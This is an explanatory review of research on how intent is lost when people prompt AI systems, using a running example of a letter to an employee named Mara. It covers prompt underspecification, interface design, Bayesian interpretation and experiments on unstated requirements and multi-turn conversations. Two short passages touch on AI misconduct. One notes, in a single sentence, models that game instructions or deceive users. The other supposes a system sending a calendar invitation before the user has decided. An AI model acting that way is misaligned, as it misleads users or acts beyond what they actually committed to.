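# Conveying intent to AI systems: requests, interfaces and the loss of meaning

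## From a goal to a judged result: where intent can be lost

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. People direct language models, and now also programs that make pictures, music and software, mostly by typing in ordinary language. The typed input is called the prompt. The person's intent is the set of conditions that a result must meet to be what they want, whether or not they have stated them. Prompts usually leave out some of these conditions. Researchers call it underspecification when a request leaves open details that the system must settle in order to act. Meaning loss is the difference between what the person meant and what the receiver took them to mean.

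These problems belong largely to human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people get machines to do what they want and how they find out whether it worked. Much of its vocabulary dates from the 1980s, and researchers have had to extend it for systems that accept any sentence as input.

### One request in five steps

Suppose a team leader types, "Write to Mara that her report needs rework," but leaves out the details he has in mind. He wants the letter to name the report's main flaw, which is that the recommendation does not follow from the figures. He also wants it to protect Mara's standing, because her colleagues may see it, and he intends to keep the Friday deadline.

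His intent starts to get lost before he types anything. At first he may have little more than a worry that a weak report will go out on Friday, and it takes some thought to turn that worry into conditions that a letter could meet or fail. If he has never considered whether to offer Mara help, he has no view for a later step to recover, and that step can at most prompt him to form one.

Then he words the request, which is where most of the loss in this example occurs. He leaves out the flaw because it seems too obvious to mention, and the deadline because it has not changed. He also leaves out her standing, because it is a matter of tone, and tone is hard to put into an instruction.

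Next, the system has to interpret the words. Glassman's *A Framework for Designing Human-Computer Communication Interfaces* separates inputs that need no inference, such as pressing a button with a fixed function, from ambiguous inputs, where the system has to infer what the person intended and can get it wrong. For example, "rework" could call for a new paragraph or a new report, and "write to" could call for a two-line message or a formal letter with a copy to personnel.

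A system can interpret a request correctly and still write a bad letter, for instance by trying so hard to spare Mara's feelings that she finds the letter condescending. The system's guesses also tend to be hidden in the output. Glassman counts the system's inferences among the things an interface can show its user, but a finished letter does not mark which sentences are based on the request and which on a guess. If the letter mentions the wrong flaw, the team leader has to notice the mistake himself.

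Intent can also be lost at the last step, when the person judges the result. They may miss feedback on the screen or misread it. A missing sentence about Friday is probably harder to spot than a false one. Glassman argues that only the person can decide when the system has understood well enough, because they have the best access to their own goals, values and context. She treats the exchange as a loop and suggests measuring it by the number of trips around the loop until the person correctly and confidently knows that the system has understood. She also allows for the exchange to end without the system understanding, as when the team leader takes the draft, rewrites half of it and has a good letter. In her view, user studies that force people to keep rephrasing at that point are misleading.

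### Norman's two gulfs

The five steps condense an older account by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In *Cognitive Engineering*, he started from the mismatch between a person's goals and intentions, which are psychological variables, and a machine's physical controls. He divided the interaction between person and machine into seven stages, listed in the university handout *Human Action Cycle Overview* (2010). A person forms a goal, forms an intention, specifies an action, executes it, perceives the state of the world, interprets that state, and evaluates the outcome.

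This path crosses two gulfs. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and the actions a system offers. Norman's example is a reel film projector. A person may just want it set up, but has to perform a long and complex sequence of actions to do so. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and what the person needs to know. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman analysed both gulfs in terms of distance, on the principle that interaction takes more effort the further a person's intentions are from what the interface provides.

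In an ordinary mail program, the team leader's gulf of execution is small. He has to find the button for a new message and the field for the address. He doesn't have to tell the program about Mara's standing, because he writes the letter himself, and conditions he has never put into words guide his choice of each sentence. He carries out his own intent, so he doesn't have to convey it to anyone.

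Prompting ends that arrangement. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes the change as a shift from operations to outcomes. Users of traditional software invoke a specific operation, such as deleting a word, while users of generative AI describe the result they want and let the system produce it. Programmers who query a database in SQL already worked this way, stating the desired result rather than the steps. Users no longer need to know the commands, but they must know what to ask for. Norman's model covered that problem in the stage of forming the intention, but most HCI research took this stage as given. The designer of a "Bold" button, for example, did not need to know why someone would click it.

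### The gulf of envisioning

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) calls the neglected stage the "gulf of envisioning", the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. Its running example is "Write a toast for Taylor". A better prompt would add that Taylor is the speaker's best friend, that the occasion is a retirement party, and that the toast should last about five minutes, have a humorous twist and wish Taylor well on the golf course. To write the longer prompt, the speaker has to do a fair amount of the planning that goes into writing a toast.

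The *capability gap* concerns what the task should be and how it should proceed. A request to cut a two-page text to one page sounds complete, but a human writer doing the job would make many choices about what to put first, which nuances to keep and which details to drop. People often discover such choices only by doing the work. Practice can even make a task harder to explain. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one, which is difficult because people leave out steps they would remember while making it.

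The *instruction gap* arises because a small change in wording can noticeably change a language model's output, even when a human listener would understand both versions the same way. This claim was about the models of early 2024, and newer ones may well be less sensitive to wording. But that would not help the team leader who knows exactly how gentle the letter should be and has no word for it.

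The *intentionality gap* appears when the output arrives. A person who states only a goal skips the planning and goes straight to evaluation, so they have no internal benchmark for judging whether the model could do better, or how. The team leader who never planned the letter can tell that the draft is polite and grammatical, but not much more. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this gap from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which comes from unclear feedback at the interface. The intentionality gap remains even when the whole letter is visible and clearly written, because the reader has no plan to compare it with.

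Typing a short prompt, looking at the result and fixing it is often enough. Subramonyam and colleagues accept that a person who needs only a satisfactory answer may do without envisioning, and that careful prompts take effort. But they argue against relying on later fixes because each round takes time for reading and rephrasing, and because people fixate on the first solution they see, so they refine it and stop looking for a different one. If the first draft to Mara is a stern formal letter, the team leader may spend four rounds softening the adjectives, even though he would have chosen a short friendly note if he had planned the message himself.

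The framework is theoretical, though it draws on cognitive research on writing and problem-solving and on an analysis of existing interfaces. The fixation studies behind it concern people and examples in general, and it does not measure how much intent is lost at each gap in practice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey, lends some support by still listing underspecified instructions among users' persistent difficulties, although its main reference for that point dates from 2023.

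### Agreeing on the goal, the method and the check

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems produce the outcomes people intend without undesirable side effects. Much of that work happens during a model's training. Terry and colleagues asked what alignment would mean within a single exchange between a user and a system. They divided it into three parts, which together they call interactive alignment. Their example is a programmer who types "Write a TODO app" (a small program for keeping a to-do list).

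*Specification alignment* is agreement between the user and the system on what to produce. The coding assistant might reply that it will build an app in JavaScript and HTML in which users can add and delete items. The programmer confirms or corrects this description until reasonably certain that the system has the right goal. Reaching agreement may also require the user to learn what the system cannot do. Specification alignment does not cover how well the system then carries out the goal. If an image generator produces a flawless photograph that lacks an object the user asked for, specification alignment has failed.

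*Process alignment* is agreement on the method. The assistant might state which libraries and coding style it will use. In other tasks, the user and the system might need to agree on which documents it may consult, or whether the computation runs on the user's own machine. For the letter to Mara, the team leader may care a good deal whether the system reads her report or works from his one sentence. When a model's real workings are too unfamiliar for people to control, Terry and colleagues suggest a surrogate process, a simplified version that people can control. They cite a spreadsheet tool whose users never see the generated code. The tool translates the code back into near-English instructions, which users edit, and then generates new code from the edited instructions. In a study by the tool's designers, participants found the instructions useful for understanding what the code did and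 for finding errors.

*Evaluation alignment* means helping people check the result, either by verifying that the output meets the objective or by understanding the output itself. For code, this help might include comments, a diagram or a test run in a closed environment. Checking can be very hard. A panel of twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem about packing spheres, and reported that they could not certify it.

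This scheme also splits Norman's gulf of execution into a specification gulf and a process gulf. The process gulf also involves evaluation, because seeing how a system arrived at a result helps a person judge it. Norman treated his gulfs as problems that good design could solve, but Terry and colleagues suspect that no design will ever completely close theirs for sufficiently advanced systems, because a very general system may be unable to convey everything it can do and may produce output that its user can't verify.

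They accept that people and systems can reach agreement before the action, during it or after it. When a wrong attempt would do almost no harm, it is quicker to look at the attempt and correct it. When an action is costly, has safety implications or cannot be undone, the user should be able to confirm the goal first. The user can correct a draft to Mara after seeing it, but should be able to confirm the goal before it is sent.

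### Interface design as part of alignment

The claim that interfaces are part of the alignment problem predates this scheme. In *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind*, the programmer Linus Lee, writing as thesephist (2022), called the text prompt a coarse and inefficient lever on an increasingly complex black box. Prompts take time to write, hold limited information and can't be adjusted smoothly. A slider would let the team leader make a letter ten per cent gentler, but a prompt has to be reworded, which may change other things about the letter.

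Lee considered this a risk as well as a nuisance. As evidence, he cited the prompt that Google's researchers had used to open conversations with their model Gopher. It contained about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions, much of which told the model to be truthful, respectful and inclusive. The people responsible for the model's conduct were therefore steering it partly through the same text box as everyone else. Lee concluded, "Human-AI interface design, then, is a part of the AI alignment problem." In a shorter note, he wrote that a person who lacks the right interface to a superhuman intelligence is like a mathematician who lacks modern notation, and he rejected both chat and prompt engineering as the answer.

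Lee instead wanted a boundary object, a sociologists' term for a thing that different communities can each work with in their own way. For example, the owner of a computer file can drag it to the trash without understanding how the disk stores it, and the software can offer the file without predicting what the owner will do with it. An equivalent for ideas would let people grasp a thought on the screen, see how it relates to other thoughts and trace where it came from. Lee admitted that he did not know what it would look like.

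Two 2026 papers use the three parts from Terry and colleagues. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* applies them to how developers test their models, and argues that a model with a high score for truthfulness still fails evaluation alignment if its users cannot verify its answers. *SPEAR* is a position paper on agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and act on a person's behalf. It defines alignment as something that people and systems have to maintain and repair over time.

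This argument holds when the system would produce the right letter if it had the right information. It does little for models that game their instructions or deceive their users, problems that Terry and colleagues explicitly exclude. Better models can also close some of the gap by themselves. Early language models followed instructions poorly, and further training on instructions did much to fix that with no change to the text box. Ziems and colleagues conclude that neither better models nor better interfaces will be enough alone, which seems the most defensible reading. Whatever its quality, a model given only the team leader's eight words would still need to learn about the flaw in Mara's report from another source.

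### Three kinds of missing detail

So far, "missing detail" has covered several things. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what the person has in mind, using distinctions drawn partly from the philosophy of action.

A detail is **underconstrained** when any reasonable choice would satisfy the person. The team leader does not care whether the letter begins "Hello Mara" or "Dear Mara".

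A detail is **underexpressed** when the person has a definite answer in mind but has not conveyed it. The flaw in the report and the Friday deadline are both examples. The person knows what the flaw is, so a letter that names a different one is wrong.

A detail is **indeterminate** when the person cares about it but does not yet have an answer. The team leader knows that he wants to protect Mara's standing, but has not worked out how. The letter could open with praise for the parts that succeed, or it could present the rework as a routine round of revision. If he sees both versions, he will reject one at once, and in doing so form a new condition.

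The prompt omits all three, so its text alone does not show which kind the system faces. But each kind needs different treatment. If the system treats the flaw as underconstrained, it will make one up. If it treats the greeting as underexpressed, it will interrupt him with a pointless question. And if it asks him to specify how the letter should protect her standing, as though he already knew, he may type the first thing that occurs to him and then be stuck with it. The labels also depend on the person. For someone in an office where forms of address matter, the greeting is underexpressed.

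### How 198 systems treat incomplete intent

Ram and colleagues used these distinctions to review a decade of research systems. They searched eleven conferences and journals of the SIGCHI community, the main professional body for HCI research, for papers from January 2016 to August 2026, and found 1,352 records. Two authors independently screened the titles and abstracts, and both rejected the same 977. The team read the remaining 375 papers in full, removed 182, and added five they already knew of, for a total of 198.

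They described each system along six facets of intent:

| Facet | What it describes | Possible values | In the letter to Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | The level at which the person pitches the request | An end state, a concrete operation, or a physical movement to reproduce | "Write to Mara" against "cut the second paragraph" |
| Gap | The kind of detail left open | Underconstrained, underexpressed, indeterminate, or none | The greeting, the flaw, the way to protect her standing |
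| Commitment | How settled the wish is | Desire, intention, or no distinction | Perhaps offering a call, against keeping Friday |
| Explicitness | How directly the input fixes the conditions | Explicit or implicit | A typed instruction against an old letter supplied as a model |
| Provenance | Who shapes the intent that the system acts on | The user, the system, or both | His own wording against a tone he picked from suggestions |
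| Temporal scope | How long the intent keeps its influence | One turn, fading, or lasting | This letter against every letter to Mara |

Both authors independently coded a random sample of 50 papers, discussed their differences, recoded, and resolved the remaining disagreements. They then split the other 148 papers between them, so about three quarters of the papers had only one coder, and met to discuss ambiguous ones. They coded the assumptions each design makes about its users, because a paper about a system cannot reveal what the users were thinking. The results therefore describe what designers build, and this method cannot show whether the designs suit the people who use them.

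The clearest pattern is that systems offer different help for different kinds of gap in intent. When intent is indeterminate, they mostly offer candidates. StoryEnsemble, a design tool, generates varied personas, problems and solutions from very little input, and uses each choice the user makes in the next stage. When intent is underconstrained, systems add structure or fill in defaults. Sonora builds three-dimensional soundscapes from spoken commands and chooses a sound's volume and position if the user hasn't, while Narrative Motion Blocks, an animation tool, provides sliders with preset values for quantities the prompt left open. When intent is underexpressed, systems propose an interpretation and ask the user to confirm or correct it. DiLogics, which automates tasks on web pages, asks for confirmation when it is uncertain which action the user meant.

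The same distinction applies to authorship. A system that offers candidates helps shape what the user wants, whereas one that asks for correction leaves the intent with the user, however much text it generates. Ram and colleagues therefore suggest asking what kind of intent the person can supply at that moment, rather than how much control each side has. The same interface feature can also serve different purposes. A clarifying question may draw out an answer the person already has or help them find one, and a panel of sliders helps only if it can express what the person wants.

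Two of their general conclusions seem slightly at odds. They report that indeterminate and underconstrained gaps make up a large part of the collection, and infer that the field deals mainly with intent that is not yet specific enough to act on. They also report that the strongest pattern is translation, in which the user states an outcome and the system converts it into parameters, and that such designs usually assume the user already has an outcome in mind. Both can be true if most of the gaps are underconstrained, meaning that the outcome is formed and only its details are missing, but the paper's wording ("predominantly", "in most cases") does not establish the proportions.

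A related finding that applies directly to Mara is that, across all three kinds of gap, systems tend to show something first and let the user react, presumably because generating candidates has become so easy. Choosing among candidates suits a user who is undecided, but it is a roundabout way to serve one who already has a definite answer. VIVID, a tool for instructors, offers four versions of a dialogue and has the instructor pick the one closest to what they already intended, which works only if the right one is among the four. The team leader could look through a dozen drafts without finding one that mentions that the recommendation does not follow from the figures, when he could have settled the matter by saying so in a single sentence.

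The choice of papers limits how far these patterns generalize. Ram and colleagues included only systems for open-ended generative work such as writing, coding and design, and excluded those that support analysis, monitoring or operational control. Open-ended work lends itself to exploring and producing candidates, so the same count among tools for accountants or pilots might give quite different results. The systems also come from academic papers, and the assistants that most people use every day may not follow the same patterns.

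Ram and colleagues found the least to report on commitment. Almost all of the 198 systems act on whatever the user communicates, without separating a tentative wish from a firm decision. Since the collection contained practically no mechanisms for this, the researchers had to describe the facet's two values from philosophy, where a desire is something to weigh against other desires and an intention settles what a person will do. They point out that commitment differs from certainty, because a system can have excellent grounds for its reading of an idea that the user is only trying out. They propose that a system should respond to a likely but weakly held wish with a preview or a suggestion, and carry out a firm one, though this is so far untested. Suppose the team leader adds "maybe offer her a call on Thursday". A system that treats all input alike will put the call into the letter as firmly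 as the Friday deadline, and if it has access to his calendar, it may send Mara the invitation before he has made up his mind.

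## How a system fills in what a single request leaves out

When a request is incomplete, the system has to guess the rest. People often do this for each other, and the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one of his examples, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener takes the last remark to mean more than it literally does, perhaps that the friend is easily tempted, because otherwise there was no reason to mention prison.

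Grice explained such inferences with a cooperative principle, which holds that people expect each contribution to a conversation to suit the conversation's purpose at that moment. His more specific maxims say that speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Listeners rely on these expectations mostly without noticing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a person who hears "Could you close the door?" closes it instead of answering yes. Grice found the same expectations in practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

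For requests to an AI system, the maxim about the amount of information probably matters most. A cooperative speaker leaves out whatever the listener can supply, so the listener can reasonably take an omission to mean that the usual thing will do. This works only if both have the same idea of what is usual or obvious. The flaw in Mara's report is obvious to the team leader only because he has read the report.

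### Interpretation as a calculation

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned part of this account into a formula. The probability of a reading, given the words, is proportional to the product of two other probabilities:

P(reading | words) ∝ P(words | reading) × P(reading)

P(reading) is the *prior*, how likely this meaning was before the speaker said anything. P(words | reading) is the *likelihood*, how likely a speaker with this meaning would be to choose these words. Dividing each reading's product of prior and likelihood by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to one. The formula is Bayes' rule, and researchers call models of this kind rational speech act (RSA) models. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes the idea as recursive, because listeners reason about how speakers choose their words and speakers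 reason about how listeners will interpret them.

The likelihood accounts for the speaker's cooperation. Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers prefer specific words, so a speaker is half as likely to choose a word that fits two objects as a word that fits only one. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table, and a speaker says "blue". The word fits both the blue square and the blue circle, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object. A speaker who meant the blue square had no more specific word. The formula therefore gives "blue" a likelihood of one half for the blue square and one third for the blue circle. If both objects were equally likely beforehand, the listener should favour the blue square by 60 to 40.

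To test the model, Frank and Goodman had 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Other participants bet on which object the speaker meant, knowing only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, so their bets reflected the prior alone. Another 263 people heard the actual word before betting on the object. The prior by itself hardly predicted this last group's bets (a correlation of 0.19), but the prior multiplied by the likelihood predicted them almost perfectly (0.99). Excluding the easy cases, where the model predicted 0 or 100, lowered the second correlation to 0.87, which is still high.

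Real requests are much less tidy than three shapes on a table. Nobody can list every letter the team leader might have in mind, and a language model does not explicitly apply this formula when it writes. The formula is still useful because it distinguishes between what a system can learn from the words and what it must supply itself.

### "Tell Mara nicely"

Suppose the team leader types "tell Mara nicely". He could want the system to soften the criticism, or to state it plainly but politely. The priors and likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

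| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of "tell Mara nicely" | Product | Probability given the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soften the criticism | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| State it plainly but politely | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The softer letter is more likely to be what the user wants. A system that sends everyone this kind of letter will satisfy about 82% of the people who type these words and fail the rest. The failures don't look like errors, because the letter is polite and fluent and does what the prompt asked. But if the team leader wanted plain speaking, Mara may finish reading the letter without realising that she has to redo the report.

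Varying the output would produce more wrong letters. A system that wrote the soft letter 82% of the time and the plain one 18% of the time would choose wrongly for about 29% of people, because it would also fail some who wanted the soft letter. With only these words to go on and only one letter to write, no system can get the failure rate below 18%.

When a request doesn't mention a detail, its wording barely helps the system infer it. "Her report needs rework" is about equally likely whether the flaw lies in the figures, the structure or the recommendation, so the likelihoods cancel out and the inference depends on the prior alone. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes such cases from ambiguity, using "underspecification" only for a clear request that lacks information needed to carry it out. It argues that ambiguity is easier to detect because the competing readings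 are present in the request, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace and the model can silently assume a value for it. "Nicely" may be an exception, since a person could easily miss that it has two readings until they receive the wrong letter.

### Which requirements models meet unprompted

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models meet unstated requirements by default. They studied the standing instructions that developers write for AI products, using three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they assembled 20 requirements, such as mentioning the destination's visa rules when giving travel advice. Some came from published prompts. A language model proposed the rest by brainstorming or studying faulty outputs, and human annotators picked out the important ones.

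They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 requirements, rotating through the list so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A script or a second language model checked each output against all 20, including the ones the prompt had left out. A person reviewed 1,095 of the second model's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

When a prompt left out a requirement, outputs met it 22.6 percentage points less often on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements and only 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply to some inputs and not others. This gap is roughly what one would expect if models fill in missing requirements with learned defaults. Most explanations of code benefit from a summary at the start, so a model can learn to write one by default, but whether to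 warn a traveler about the weather depends on the trip. Models also guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts, which suggests that developers often ask for things the model would have done anyway. However, the 41.1% figure depends heavily on which requirements are tested. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the models guessed only 25.1% of the requirements.

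These defaults are also unstable. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that 5.9% of unstated requirements were met over 20% less often after an update, almost twice the share of stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce output that was easy to skim. When the rest of the prompt changed, the rate at which outputs met requirements varied more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. They summarize both results by describing underspecified prompts as twice as likely to regress when the model or prompt changes.

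A developer can easily miss such a regression. If a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs and the model violates it in half of those cases, the developer has to read about 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, assuming they recognise it. Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for ordinary users, who need only one satisfactory answer. That seems right for a single letter to Mara, but it is less reassuring for a manager who reuses the same short prompt every month and gets harsher letters after an update.

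Stating every requirement in the prompt did not reliably work. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflict, as when a prompt asks for an explanation that a novice can follow and also for an account of how the code handles errors. Models also missed requirements that had no obvious conflict with the others. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with the instruction to use analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%.

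Yang and colleagues got better results by deliberately leaving some requirements out of the prompt, using a program to search for the best subset to state. This raised average satisfaction across all the requirements, stated or not, by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long lists better, though the general pattern held for the somewhat newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

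### Well-sourced answers to a different question

What a request leaves out matters more when a system works on it for a long time. Deep research agents plan a series of searches, read what they find and write a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when these agents start from an incomplete question.

Over two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction asked an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. When an answer fell short, they reworded the query until they were satisfied with the result. This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries, and in 176 of them the final query contained information that the first one lacked. The missing information concerned scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these pairs, precise terminology in 37%, and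 preferences about the answer in 33%. In about a fifth of the pairs, the first query lacked more than one kind of information.

Three people is a very small sample, and they shared only the questions that had gone wrong the first time, so we can't estimate from these figures how often queries are incomplete in general. We also can't tell from the pairs whether the researchers already had the missing details in mind (underexpressed) or settled on them only after reading an answer (indeterminate).

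For the main experiment, Wen and colleagues used a language model to remove the same kinds of detail from the questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the rewritten questions by hand. To test whether these were realistic, they asked GPT-4o to tell them apart from queries the three researchers had typed. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, not much better than chance. Three agents then answered both the complete and the reduced questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro used each benchmark's scoring rubric to score every answer on how well it met the needs expressed in the *complete* question. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

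| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.308 |
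| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.524 | 0.495 | 0.489 | 0.496 | 0.377 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.414 | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.207 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.441 | 0.407 | 0.358 | 0.258 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.391 | 0.387 | 0.359 | 0.325 | 0.214 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.423 | 0.390 | 0.350 | 0.259 |

Removing everything lowered the agents' scores by roughly a quarter to two thirds. Removing only the scope or the precise terms lowered them less, though most of these drops were still statistically significant. Removing the preferences had the smallest effect, and it was often not significant. But few questions contained preferences (only 27 in ResearchQA), so the evidence in this column is the weakest in the table.

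Individual cases look much as the Bayesian account would predict, in that the harm from an omission depends on whether the person wanted the typical case. One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that controls bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question was about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Leaving out "moderate-to-severe" didn't change the score of 1.0, because the answer covered severe cases anyway.

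Wen and colleagues checked how many of the cited documents supported the claims attached to them, for two of the agents on two benchmarks, and found no significant change when the questions were reduced. With all details removed, the share of supporting documents went from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu. A reader who checks the sources of such a report will therefore find nothing to suggest that it answers a different question from the one they had in mind.

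In most runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that information was missing, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification most often, in 18.1% of runs on the fully reduced ResearchQA questions, compared with 1.2% for Tongyi and 0.2% for DR Tulu. When all details were removed, a smaller share of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and a larger share came from neither the question nor anything the agent had read. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were falling back on what they had learned in training. The result is consistent with this, but the measure only traces words, so a synonym of the user's term would presumably also count as new.

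Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the answers, so the exact values may reflect its quirks, although any consistent leniency should largely cancel out when comparing two answers to the same question. The larger problem is that the experiment scored the agents on details it had deliberately hidden from them, so they were bound to lose some points. A human librarian who got the same vague question and couldn't ask for clarification would also have lost points. But a librarian who could ask probably would have, so the fact that the agents didn't ask is more informative than the size of the drop in their scores.

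### How people handle each other's requests

*Beyond Prompts* (2024), an early and very small study, compared working with GPT-4 to working with a human assistant. Its eight participants formed four teams, each with a user and an assistant. Each user worked on a task, such as choosing a gift or learning web development, once with GPT-4 and once with the human assistant, who could also consult GPT-4.

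The human assistants asked about the user's situation, asked why the user had said something, and checked whether their suggestions fitted. When they used GPT-4, they passed on only the suggestions that seemed relevant. GPT-4 on its own answered with long lists without asking questions. Users told a human assistant what was wrong with a suggestion and why, but with GPT-4 they tended to pick the parts they liked and move on, so they gave it less information about what they wanted even though it had to guess more.

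Since the assistants had the same model available, knowledge of gifts or web development can't easily explain the difference. But users could speak to the assistants and had to type to GPT-4, which may account for some of it. With four pairs, the study can only suggest what to look for. It also tested GPT-4 as it was in early 2024. Later systems do sometimes ask questions, as GPT-5.4 did, though that doesn't show they ask at the right moments.

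### Would a better model solve the problem?

A better model can improve the prior. Suppose an older model had the priors in the Mara example reversed, with 0.3 for softening the criticism and 0.7 for plain speaking. With the same likelihoods, the products are 0.24 and 0.28, so this model writes the plain letter, which is the wrong one for the 82% of people who wanted the softer letter. A model that has learned the true proportions writes the wrong letter for only 18%. Learning more about people in general will not reduce that 18% any further, because when two people type the same words in the same situation and want different letters, the words fit both intents, however capable the model is.

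The experiments are consistent with this, though none isolates it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. Wen and colleagues report that the agents that scored best on complete questions generally lost the most when details were missing. They interpret this as greater sensitivity, but the better agents also had more points to lose, and on ResearchQA all three agents lost between 60% and 65% of their score.

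A common way to detect an ambiguous request is to give the model the same prompt several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This can miss the ambiguity if the model reads the request the same way every time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the technique on programming problems. One problem asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, whole or decimal, every time, but the problem's author had wanted the largest whole number, so all the answers were wrong.

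Richter and Papadakis found that programs generated from a flawed description often agree with each other and are still wrong. On a set of 378 short Python problems whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, three models produced ten programs that all behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the problems. The ten programs agreed and were wrong for 23% to 55% of the problems, compared with 10% to 16% with the original descriptions. Disagreement rose on average when the descriptions got worse, so it is a useful warning, but agreement offers little reassurance. Richter and Papadakis estimate that reducing the risk of missing a possible reading to below 1% would take 300 attempts per problem, at a cost of over $391 for the set.

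Not all of these agreed errors come from misreading. On harder competition problems, making the description vaguer left the rate of agreed errors almost unchanged, so the models may have found those problems too difficult. And no reading could satisfy every sentence of the contradictory descriptions. But the pattern on the short problems is what we would expect from a system that reliably chooses the likelier reading. If the model wrote ten soft letters to Mara, that would show it is confident, but the team leader could still be one of the 18%.

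To do better, the system needs information that the request doesn't contain. Suppose it learns that Mara's colleagues will see the letter, and this raises the prior for softening the criticism from 0.7 to 0.9. The failure rate then drops from 18% to about 5%. But the system can't learn who will see Mara's letter from training on other people's letters, because that fact is specific to her office.

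## Keeping track of intent over a conversation

A later message can supply what the first one left out. The team leader might ask for a letter to Mara, read the draft, and only then mention that her recommendation does not follow from the figures. People often reveal what they want bit by bit, and chat programs encourage it. By the end, the system may have every detail it needs, but the details are scattered among its own replies and ideas the user has since dropped, so it has to work out which ones still belong to the request.

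### Splitting one request into several messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models do this with a method they call sharding. It splits a complete instruction into small pieces, or shards, and gives the model at most one per turn. One of their tasks is a school arithmetic problem. In its complete form, it explains that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour for a fight with his sister but loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and asks when he will have 60. The sharded version spreads this over five messages:

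| Shard | What it tells the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants to know how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight |
| 2 | His opponent is his sister |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour |
| 4 | He needs 60 |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes |

The answer is five hours, because melting reduces Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers after the fourth shard will probably output three hours, and then has to abandon that answer when a later shard adds the melting.

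Another language model played the user, choosing the shard that best suited the conversation so far and rewording it to fit. Laban and Hayashi ran over 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, programming and database queries. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the same models received the complete instruction at once. (The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a drop of only 28%, but its results by model support the 39% figure.) When the models received all the shards as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their score on the complete instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

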